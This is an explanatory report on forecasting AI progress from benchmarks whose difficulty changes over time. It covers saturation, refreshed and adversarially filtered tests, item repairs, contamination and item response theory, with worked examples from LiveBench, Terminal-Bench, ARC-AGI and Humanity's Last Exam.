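# Forecasting AI progress on benchmarks whose difficulty changes over time

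## Why a score on a changing benchmark cannot be read as a trend

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. Each question or task is called an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on subjects like mathematics, programming and biology. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and customers and officials use them to compare models. Forecasters plot the best score against the date, draw a line through the points and extend it.

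That procedure assumes that the test stays the same, but many tests change. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Between those dates, the firm had rebuilt the index with new tests and harder selections from old ones, so the five-point fall does not show whether the best models had improved.

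### Saturation

Makers change benchmarks mainly because the leading models all come to score close to the maximum. The differences between their scores are then no larger than chance would produce, so the benchmark no longer tells the models apart. Researchers call this saturation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Developers then often stop publishing the score. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, was once standard in model announcements, but several leading models now score above 90 on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with no reported MMLU result, though it notes that a developer can have other reasons for leaving a number out.

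Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 language-model benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary by chance. They converted this ratio into an index that approaches 1 as the gap closes. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means the gap on each of those was at most about 0.6 standard errors.

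The exact count deserves some caution. Akhtar and colleagues treated large tests as much smaller than they are (10,000 items count as 100), which widens the standard error. When they dropped that adjustment, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but more than four-fifths of them moved to a different one of the five saturation bands. The index also rises when the top models have similarly low scores. The team calls this stagnation, and it may end with the next advance in models.

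Akhtar and colleagues classed 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old as saturated, against 42.9% of those under two years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private made no measurable difference either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The team advises benchmark makers to write larger tests and update them regularly. That is good advice for ranking this year's models, but it makes forecasting harder because scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable.

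### Four ways in which makers change a benchmark

Some makers replace benchmark items on a schedule, mainly to keep the items out of training data. Developers train models on internet text, which includes published test questions, and a model that saw a question in training may recall the answer instead of working it out. A benchmark that changes in this way is a refreshed benchmark. For example, *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update. New items could match the old ones in difficulty, but replacing them on a schedule does not ensure this. Any change in item difficulty over time, intended or not, is difficulty drift.

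Other benchmark makers choose new items because current models fail them, which produces an adversarially updated benchmark. An early example is *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a web platform on which people try to write items that a current model gets wrong and another person gets right. Each round starts with the best models available at the time. One Dynabench task began from an existing dataset built in this way, in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models that scored above 90% on two older tests of that skill could not get past 50% on the dataset's second and third rounds. *ArenaBencher* (2025) automates the process using feedback from several models, and the rewritten tests are markedly harder.

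The same kind of selection shaped Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that a question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and reviewers cut them to 2,500 for the public set. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, scored 2.7%. The organisers call such low scores "partially by design" and warn against reading small movements near zero as progress, since a model can fail a question during filtering and later get it right by luck.

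Benchmark makers can also make a test harder by removing questions that models already solve. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions, and for its index Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The best result so far on the remaining 40 is 72%. A model with that score would get 84% on the full set if it also solved the 30 removed questions. The twelve-point difference comes entirely from the choice of questions. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out that such filtering can also remove whole skills that the task requires, because the model used as the filter has already mastered them, which makes the test narrower as well as harder.

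A maker may instead retire the old test and publish a harder successor. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks from 2018, saturated within a year, and its makers followed it with SuperGLUE. Kiela and colleagues reported in 2021 that models had already passed the human score on SuperGLUE. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests currently in its index and fourteen retired ones, several of which are earlier editions of the nine. People still join the old and new series by accident, despite the new name or version number, whenever they ask how models are doing on "the leading mathematics benchmark". Joining Epoch AI's figures in this way would show a fall from 92%, the score of GPT-4 (released in March 2023) on the school-level word problems of GSM8K, to 27%, the score of GPT-5 (released in August 2025) on FrontierMath, whose problems take research mathematicians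 hours.

Finally, benchmark makers repair faulty items. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, from June 2026, corrected errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key limits the score a model can reach, so a repair can raise scores even when no model has changed. The effect can also be small. When Scale AI removed errors and easily searchable questions from Humanity's Last Exam in April 2025, scores stayed about the same.

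The four kinds of change often happen together. In a single release in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had saturated from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, added new ones and revised ambiguous or mistaken ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average. The wider revision of the index also changed the gaps between models. The highest effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat the lowest by 10 points on the previous version of the index and by 20 on the new one.

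Scoring can also be adjusted for difficulty without changing any items. The scorer estimates how hard each item or test is from the pattern of results, then reports an estimate of the model's ability instead of a percentage correct. Epoch AI does this across many benchmarks, inferring their difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. Artificial Analysis now publishes another index of this kind, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, for comparing models released years apart. On such a scale, a model's score can change when the scorer adds data and recalculates the estimates, even though the model has answered nothing new and no item has changed.

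### Ability minus difficulty

Suppose that one number, the ability, sums up how good a model is, and that another number on the same scale, the difficulty, sums up how hard a test is. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. As ability rises above difficulty the success rate climbs, quickly at first and then ever more slowly as it nears 100%. Below the halfway point it falls away towards zero in the same fashion. The resulting S-shape is the logistic curve:

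score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The unit on this scale is the logit. A success rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of success, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so 73% corresponds to one logit. A rate of 50% (even odds) corresponds to zero, 88% to two logits and 95% to three. Each further logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Turned round, the formula reads

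ln(score / (1 − score)) = ability − difficulty

and this second form contains the central problem. The score fixes the difference between two quantities and neither quantity by itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, with an extra term for how steeply each one's score rises. They note that anyone may add the same amount to every ability and every difficulty without altering a single predicted score.

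Take a benchmark whose makers harden it by one logit a year, and suppose that the best model scores 50% every year.

| Year | Difficulty of the current version | Ability of the best model | Score on the current version | Score it would get on the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 95% |

The published series is a flat line. If the first version of the test had been kept unchanged, the scores would have been 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. But the line would also be flat if neither the models nor the test had changed, and someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which happened. A rising line is also ambiguous. An increase from 50% to 73% means that ability rose by two logits if the test became one logit harder, but that it did not rise at all if the test became one logit easier.

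Freezing the benchmark removes this ambiguity but brings back saturation. In the last column, ability grows by exactly one logit a year, but the score gains 23 points, then 15, then 7. A straight line through the first-year and third-year scores would predict 107% for the fourth year. Measurement also becomes less precise near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 equally hard items, the standard error of a model's ability is about 0.2 logits when it scores 50% and nearly 0.5 when it scores 95%, because the estimate then depends on only a few failures. Benchmark makers therefore have a statistical reason to keep their tests hard.

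GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a set of mock competition problems, according to Epoch AI. On the simple curve above, that puts the two mathematics tests about seven logits apart in difficulty. This estimate is rough because it uses a score rounded to 1% and assumes that both scores rise equally steeply with ability, but a gap anywhere near that size would far exceed several years of the progress in the example.

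### What a forecaster may want to know

Anyone forecasting the score on a live benchmark's leaderboard at a future date must predict how its makers will change the tasks as well as how capable the models will be. White and colleagues loosely aim for success rates between 30% and 70% among the top models on each task. If they keep to that, "about half" is a reasonable forecast for any year, whether or not AI progress continues.

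Other forecasters want to predict the ability of the best future models, whatever test is in use by then. They need to know how much each revision changed the benchmark's difficulty, which they can estimate only if some items or some models appear in both the old and new versions. Their forecast is then a number on an abstract scale. A forecast that models will gain two logits by 2028 may be accurate and still not show what those models will be able to do.

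The third target is the date when AI will be able to do a real-world task, such as carrying out a research project without help. Forecasting this date requires everything an ability forecast needs, plus a reason to think that a certain ability on the tests goes with success at the real task. That link is often weak. Humanity's Last Exam states that high accuracy on it would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

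Safety cases depend on this third target. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, and a developer may base part of it on the claim that models will not reach some dangerous capability before a certain date. Suppose the capability requires an ability two logits above that of today's best model, and the developer is watching the benchmark in the table. The developer would conclude from the flat scores that models are not approaching the threshold, when at one logit a year they will cross it in two years.

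## How updating a benchmark changes its difficulty

The rise of one logit a year in that example was an assumption. To measure the drift of a real benchmark, researchers run the same models on the old and new versions. A released model's ability doesn't change, so any change in its score beyond random variation comes from the test. Measured drift ranges from about 0.05 logits to shifts large enough to lower scores from 85% to nearly the level of guessing.

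### Scheduled refreshes

LiveBench's difficulty changed very little over its first two updates. The first added 90 questions on spatial reasoning and coding, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132 mathematics questions. White and colleagues report that the average score fell by about 1.2% among the models that stayed on the leaderboard throughout, which means difficulty rose by at most 0.05 on the logit scale.

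The new questions differed from the old ones by more than this average suggests. About 78% of the final 1,000 questions had been there from the start, so the other 22% must account for the whole fall. If every question counted equally, the new ones would be as much as five points harder than those they joined or replaced, though this estimate is rough because LiveBench averages by category first. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between successive versions, which is 1 when the order is identical, was above 0.997, partly because the versions shared questions.

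White and colleagues also designed LiveBench to get somewhat harder over time. When they replace tasks, they favor replacing older ones and those easiest for current models. Replacing old tasks could make the benchmark harder or easier, but replacing easy ones makes it harder as models improve. LiveBench is therefore partly an adversarially updated benchmark, even though its creators add questions mainly to keep them out of training data. An unchanged model's score will tend to fall slightly at each update, and a plot of the leading scores will understate how much newer models have improved.

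Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, tried to keep the content of their benchmark steady. They built tasks from sessions in which one company's employees used an AI agent, a model that works through a job with software tools. They then repeated the procedure on a later batch of sessions and compared the mix of work in the two batches. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common, stayed below 0.05, so employees were asking for much the same kinds of work. Similar mixes can still differ in difficulty, because one request to fix a program can be far harder than another. The later batch also yielded only 34 finished tasks, so a model's score on them would have a standard error of about nine points.

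### Harder contests or contaminated ones

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each contest. Solutions to contest problems circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call the presence of test items or their answers in training data contamination. To avoid it, users can count only the problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

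Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o did much worse on LeetCode problems published after October 2023, the stated cutoff for its training data. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral showed similar drops at other dates. The researchers took these drops as a sign of likely contamination.

Later contests might also have been harder. Jain and colleagues guarded against this by drawing mostly on the easier rounds and leaving out problems that the contest sites rated above a threshold. The sites' difficulty labels suggest that the mix stayed steady, with 36% of the full set labelled easy and 24% hard, compared with 36% and 25% of the problems from September 2023 onwards. But the sites set these labels for human contestants, so problems with the same label can still become harder for models.

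In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie used control models to separate the two explanations. They tested models on a later edition of LiveCodeBench with 1,055 problems. For each model, they took its success rate on problems from the 160 days before its cutoff and subtracted its rate on problems from the 160 days after. They did the same calculation around the same date for two controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data run past the last problem in the set. The controls could have seen the problems on both sides of the date, so memorisation should not cause their scores to change there. If they do worse on the later problems, those problems are probably harder.

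Suppose the tested model's success rate falls by 15 points across its cutoff and the controls' rate falls by 6. The contests then account for 6 points of the fall, and contamination accounts for the excess 9. Zhang and Stadie estimated an actual excess of 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. They found no significant excess for either model at the other dates they tried. The GPT-4o result is firmer because it was about the same with either control alone, whereas the Claude estimate fell to 7.9 points, just short of statistical significance, when they adjusted for the difficulty labels.

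The subtraction works only if the later contests became harder by the same amount for the tested model and the controls. When Zhang and Stadie applied the method to GPT-5, with different controls, they got an excess of minus 11.9 points, which makes no sense as a measure of contamination. The controls had gained more than GPT-5 on the newer problems. Zhang and Stadie distrust the estimates of 14.5 to 16.8 points for GPT-4o, which they got by using an older version of GPT-4 as the control. That model's training ended before any of the contests took place, but its performance from quarter to quarter bore little relation to GPT-4o's. How much harder the contests became depends partly on which model is answering, so a single figure for difficulty drift is incomplete.

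Zhang and Stadie prove that, without some outside reference, a model's scores before and after its training cutoff are consistent with any amount of contamination, including none. They also tested five leading models on forecasting questions about real events that happened after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally read as contamination. They did better because their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over the same short period, the gaps became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

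Contamination can greatly inflate benchmark scores. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of pairs of models that differ only in whether their training text included certain test questions. Including one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40 points.

It also helps most on the hardest items. Let p be the chance that a model solves a problem honestly, and w the chance that it reproduces a memorised solution instead. Its success rate becomes

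p + w(1 − p)

With w at 20%, the model's success rate rises from 90% to 92% on an easy problem and from 10% to 28% on a hard one, a gain of about 0.2 logits on the easy problem and more than 1.2 on the hard one. An unedited benchmark therefore becomes easier as its problems spread, and the hardest problems lose the most difficulty.

### Repairs and broken tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, and a program checks the result. Before release, its makers put it through human review, automated auditing and attempts to cheat it. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still found defects in 28 of the tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026), and they released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

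Some tasks had more than one kind of defect. In 16 tasks, the instructions didn't match what the checking program accepted as a solution. Eight allowed too little time, memory or other computing resources. The remaining kind affected 12 tasks and arose after release, when an outside resource that the task relied on, such as a software package or website, changed.

The results do not show that such breakage makes a benchmark harder. In the eight tasks where it was the only defect, agents passed slightly less often after the repair (40% on average) than before it (45%). The pass rate fell most on a task where a broken installation had caused the checking program to accept wrong answers.

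Overall, the repairs made the benchmark easier. The average pass rate on the 28 tasks rose from 35% to 48%, which raised the score on all 89 tasks by about four percentage points, or a little under 0.2 logits. Five tasks account for 63% of the total change in pass rates. On one of these, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old checking program had marked valid solutions as wrong.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places, but individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. The strongest agents tended to gain the most, because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents fail whether or not the checking program works. The two weakest agents' scores fell. A forecaster who joined the best scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 into one series would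 therefore see a jump of several points that better models did not cause.

Different fixes for the same defect can also leave a task easier or harder. The Chinese developer Z.ai had already published its own corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where the instructions and the checking program did not match, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the program checks. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the program to accept any correct solution, because they thought the longer instructions revealed part of the answer.

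The time limit is also part of a task's difficulty. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one set of supporting software than with another, but most of that gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as long. So under a fixed limit, a system can raise its score by getting faster, without becoming able to solve anything new.

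### Keeping only what current models fail

Makers of adversarially updated benchmarks try to raise difficulty in two main ways. The first, used by Dynabench, is to have people write items against a live model, which is often called human-and-model-in-the-loop collection. Writers see immediately whether the model gets an item right and earn a reward when it fails. This method produced Adversarial NLI, the dataset from which Dynabench's sentence-pair task began, with the language models BERT and RoBERTa as the opponents. The second way is to remove items that a model already solves from an existing pool.

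Both methods select items based on which ones particular models fail, and this distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of questions, and their failures are independent. If a benchmark maker keeps only the questions that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test while B still scores 50%, even though the two models are equally able. Even a weaker model that solves only 40% of the pool would beat A by 40 points if its failures were also independent of A's.

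This matters for forecasts because test builders usually filter with the best models available at the time. If B came out six months after A, the leading score would rise from 0% to 50% without any progress.

Real models fail many of the same questions, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between A's and B's results on the pool were 0.6, B would score 20% on the selected questions. If the two models failed exactly the same questions, B would also score 0%. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions with several models. This puts all of those models at a disadvantage, but a new model that fails different questions still has the same advantage over them.

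*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these distortions on the language models of the time. Phang and colleagues used a filtering method called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on an "adversary" model's internal representations of random subsets of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few such items remain. They filtered four datasets this way, using 18 different models as adversaries, and then tested all 18 on the remaining items.

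Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries made them harder still. On MNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly, as expected from the example of A and B.

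Some of the instability may be noise. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues also found that AFLite kept an unusually high share of the items on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on disputed answers. They saw similar signs in Adversarial NLI and another dataset that people had written to fool models, but had too few such datasets to draw firm conclusions. Using several models to update a benchmark, as *ArenaBencher* does, reduces the dependence on any one of them.

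### What many rounds of adversarial updating do

Dynabench was meant to repeat the process over many rounds. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses the results of this repetition mathematically. In its model, developers train a classifier whose error rate on the current data is at most a small number ε. Annotators then find the cases it gets wrong, and the organisers mix these into the data for the next round. The goal is a classifier with an error rate far below ε on all the cases that matter.

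Shirali and colleagues prove that the first three rounds bring the error down to the order of ε². For example, suppose that ε is 1%, the starting data are representative, and the organisers weight each source of data equally. The first classifier fails on at most 1% of cases, and those failures make up half of the data for the second round. The second classifier's error on the second round's data is also at most 1%, so it fails on at most 2% of the first classifier's failures. The two classifiers therefore fail together on at most 0.02% of all cases. By the same reasoning, the limit is 0.03% for the first and third classifiers and 0.06% for the second and third. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them fail, which is at most 0.11% of cases.

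They also prove that further rounds are not guaranteed to bring any gain, because as new failures are added to the data, a later classifier can fail on cases that earlier ones got right. In their simulations on two common datasets, performance also stopped improving after a few rounds. A more elaborate design, which runs several such sequences and combines the resulting models, can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but it requires far more data collection and coordination.

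This stalling result applies when developers train classifiers on the benchmark's own data, as researchers did with Adversarial NLI, but not when the questions are used only for measurement, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

Shirali and colleagues' other main result, which is more relevant to current tests, is that a dynamic benchmark fills up with mislabelled questions when some labels are wrong. Suppose that 2% of the questions in a pool are mislabelled and that a model really fails another 2%. Half of its apparent failures are then mislabelled questions. If a better model really fails only 0.5%, mislabelled questions make up four-fifths of its apparent failures. Filtering with better models therefore produces a set with a larger share of mislabelled questions, unless people check the questions afterwards. An undetected error looks exactly like a very hard question and can hold scores down for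 years.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series shows how quickly AI systems can reach high scores on successive versions of a test. AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but uses harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small interactive environments that players must master by trial and error.

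On the first version of ARC-AGI, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% that December (Chollet, 2024, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported 3% for o3 on the second version. When the third version came out, people could solve all of its environments, and leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The November 2026 scores below come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

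| Version | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | more than 4 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 8 months |

Whether ARC-AGI-3 counts as saturated depends on the test set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one.

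These results are good evidence that newer models can do things that older ones could not. The selection effect probably explains little of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Leading models from several developers failed almost everything when the benchmark launched, so a new model of equal ability would most likely have failed too.

It is much less clear that progress has sped up. How long a test lasts depends on how far above the best models it starts as well as on how fast models improve. Suppose ability grows by a steady two logits a year. The best models will take four years to score 50% on a test that starts eight logits above them, 18 months on one that starts three logits above, and eight months on one that starts one and a third logits above. ARC-AGI-1 appeared when language models were nowhere near solving it, whereas its successors' makers could see what current models could do. If test makers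 generally aim just above the current frontier, models will also tend to do well quickly on the tests in a combined index, whatever the pace of progress.

The launch scores do not show this starting distance. Success rates of 1% and 0.01% are 4.6 logits apart, but on a test of 100 tasks, a model with either rate would usually solve zero or one. Two tests can therefore both start "near 0%" even if models will take years longer to do well on one than on the other.

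Scores can also climb quickly for reasons that have little to do with general progress. If the items in a test are similar, a model that can solve one can solve most of them, so the score rises sharply once models reach that level. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at 5% or below for four years, then reached 87.5% within a year. Developers may also work specifically on a well-known test, or use more computing power on each answer. The o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the organisers' spending limit and needed far more computation to reach 87.5%.

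Determining whether progress has sped up requires results from the same models on successive versions of a benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are a start, but one model is not enough, because it may be better suited to grid puzzles than to interactive environments.

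## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together from the pattern of correct answers when several AI models answer the same items. Educational testers developed it in the twentieth century for human exams, where candidates often sit different papers. AI researchers now apply it to language models.

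### The formulas

The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, applies the logistic curve to single items instead of whole tests. If θ is a model's ability and b is an item's difficulty, the model's chance of success is

P = σ(θ − b)

where σ stands for that curve. Take a model with ability 1 and three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 2. The differences are 2, 1 and −1 logits, so the chances of success are 88%, 73% and 27%. Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same formula, with an opponent in place of the item.

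Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this with a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The Rasch model is the special case in which every a is 1. If a is 2 for the three items above, the same AI model's chances of answering them correctly become 98%, 88% and 12%. The extra term that Ho and colleagues use for whole benchmarks plays the same role as a.

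On multiple-choice items, even a very weak model will sometimes be right. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, handle this with a guessing parameter g, the chance of getting the item right by luck:

P = g + (1 − g)σ(θ − b)

With four options, the guessing rate g is 25%. A model with ability 1 then has a 45% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty 2, compared with 27% under the Rasch formula. An analyst who ignored guessing would estimate the model's ability at about 1.8 from that 45%.

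Another parameter lowers the top of the curve, for items that even the best models get wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used it to look for wrong answer keys. Stronger models usually do better than weak ones on a hard item, but they do worse if its key is wrong, because they tend to find the true answer and get marked wrong for it. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with a curve that can reach 100% and once with a curve that ends at zero, and flagged the items that the second curve fitted better. They used answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to have wrong keys, after reviewing assessments from several strong models. Testing a wide range of models can therefore expose many errors that would look like very hard questions if only the best models were tested.

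### From a table of successes to two sets of numbers

Suppose that three models each attempt three items 100 times, with these numbers of successes:

| | Easy item | Middle item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73 | 50 | 12 |
| Model B | 88 | 73 | 27 |
| Model C | 95 | 88 | 50 |

The first step is to convert each success rate to logits. Model A's row becomes 1, 0 and −2, model B's becomes 2, 1 and −1, and model C's becomes 3, 2 and 0. Each number is the model's ability minus a difficulty.

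The entries in each column share the same difficulty, so differences between them must come from the models. B is one logit above A in every column, and C is one logit above B. Ability is constant across a row, so differences there must come from the items. The middle item is one logit harder than the easy one, and the hard item is two logits harder than the middle one.

The table determines these gaps but not the zero point. If the analyst sets the middle item's difficulty to 0, the items are at −1, 0 and 2 and the models at 0, 1 and 2. If the analyst sets the average ability to 0 instead, the models are at −1, 0 and 1 and the items at −2, −1 and 1. The two sets of numbers reproduce the table equally well.

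In real tables, a model often attempts each item only once, so each cell holds a success (100%) or a failure (0%), and neither has a finite logit. A computer program therefore searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table most probable. It starts from a guess, calculates P for every cell, and multiplies together P for each success and 1 − P for each failure. It then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to make this product larger.

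In the Rasch model, the product is largest when the expected number of successes equals the actual number for every model and every item. Suppose a new model solves two of the three items above, which have difficulties −1, 0 and 2. Its expected number of successes is 1.35 at ability 0 and 1.88 at ability 1. It reaches 2 at an ability of about 1.24, which is the estimate. The program then re-estimates the difficulties from the new abilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

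The Rasch estimate is the same whichever two items the model solved, but the two-parameter estimate depends on which two, because it gives more weight to successes on items with higher discrimination.

This method cannot estimate the difficulty of an item that every model solves or every model fails. If all of them fail, raising the estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate has no upper limit. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every model except the specialised ones gave the same answer. Sun and colleagues assume that abilities and difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero. That keeps every estimate finite, but the estimate for an unsolved item then depends heavily on the assumption. Hernández-Orallo (2026) notes in *Artificiality's First Exam* that IRT cannot predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has solved. It therefore cannot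 show how far models were from solving a benchmark at launch if their scores were near zero.

The unit of the scale also needs a convention. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b), and therefore every prediction, unchanged. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting all discriminations to 1. Land and Bikel instead pull the average ability towards 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, towards 1. One unit on their scale is then roughly one standard deviation of the models they tested. Adding some very weak models would increase the spread and so shrink the gaps between the other models, even though those models had not changed. Progress of one unit a year on one such scale may therefore be faster or slower than one unit a year on another.

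### How much an item reveals

Some items say more about a model's ability than others. Statisticians measure this with a quantity called information, which Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Information Function*, trace to R. A. Fisher. It is the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate, so more information means a smaller error. In the two-parameter model, one item contributes

a²P(1 − P)

The total Fisher information about ability is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of that total.

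P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If the item is three logits too easy, P is 95% and P(1 − P) is 0.045, less than a fifth of the maximum. This is why ability estimates from saturated tests have wide error bars. A tester would need about 550 items that are three logits too easy to match the precision of 100 well-matched ones.

High discrimination helps only when an item's difficulty is close to the ability being measured. When the two match, an item with *a* = 2 provides four times as much information as one with *a* = 1. When both items are three logits too easy, the item with *a* = 2 provides only about a fifth as much as the other. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) gives the general rule that an item's information, summed over all abilities, equals *a*. Steeper items concentrate their information in a narrower range of abilities, so a benchmark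 made of them is very precise for a while and then saturates abruptly.

Testers can use the formula to choose items for each model, which is called adaptive testing. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that is most informative at that level. Better models get harder items, so most models answer about half their items correctly and can be compared only by their ability estimates.

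Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tried this on 65 models and about 110,000 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, they estimated the item parameters from 55 of the models and tested the other ten. A new model's answers to 16 well-chosen items were enough to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Choosing items with their cost in mind as well reduced the tokens (short pieces of text) processed to reach that accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

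An error of 7 points is small enough to place a model roughly but too large to rank leading models that are a few points apart. With 128 items, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. The method also requires the 55 models to have answered every item beforehand. If a new model is better than all of them, the program will run out of items that are hard enough and have a known difficulty.

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published Rasch difficulties for the items of 25 popular benchmarks to examine how well they cover the range of difficulty. On eight of them, the widest gap between neighbouring items was at least a tenth of the range from the easiest item to the hardest. In AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that many developers use to monitor training, the five widest gaps made up half of that range. Small tests will always have gaps, but in HumanEval, a programming test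 with 164 items, the five widest still made up 42% of the range.

Sun and colleagues prove that if an AI model improves only on items whose difficulty falls inside such a gap, the benchmark may not detect the improvement at all, however often the test is repeated. The Rasch model rules out this worst case because it assumes that any rise in ability improves the chance of success on every item. The gaps therefore matter to a forecaster mainly if real progress is more uneven than the Rasch model allows.

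### Whether one ability is enough

In both the Rasch and two-parameter models, an AI model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. Real results do not always follow this pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly did slightly better than o3 on the 2025 AIME. But on one of the proof-writing tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. If both differences are real, a single ability value for each AI model cannot account for them.

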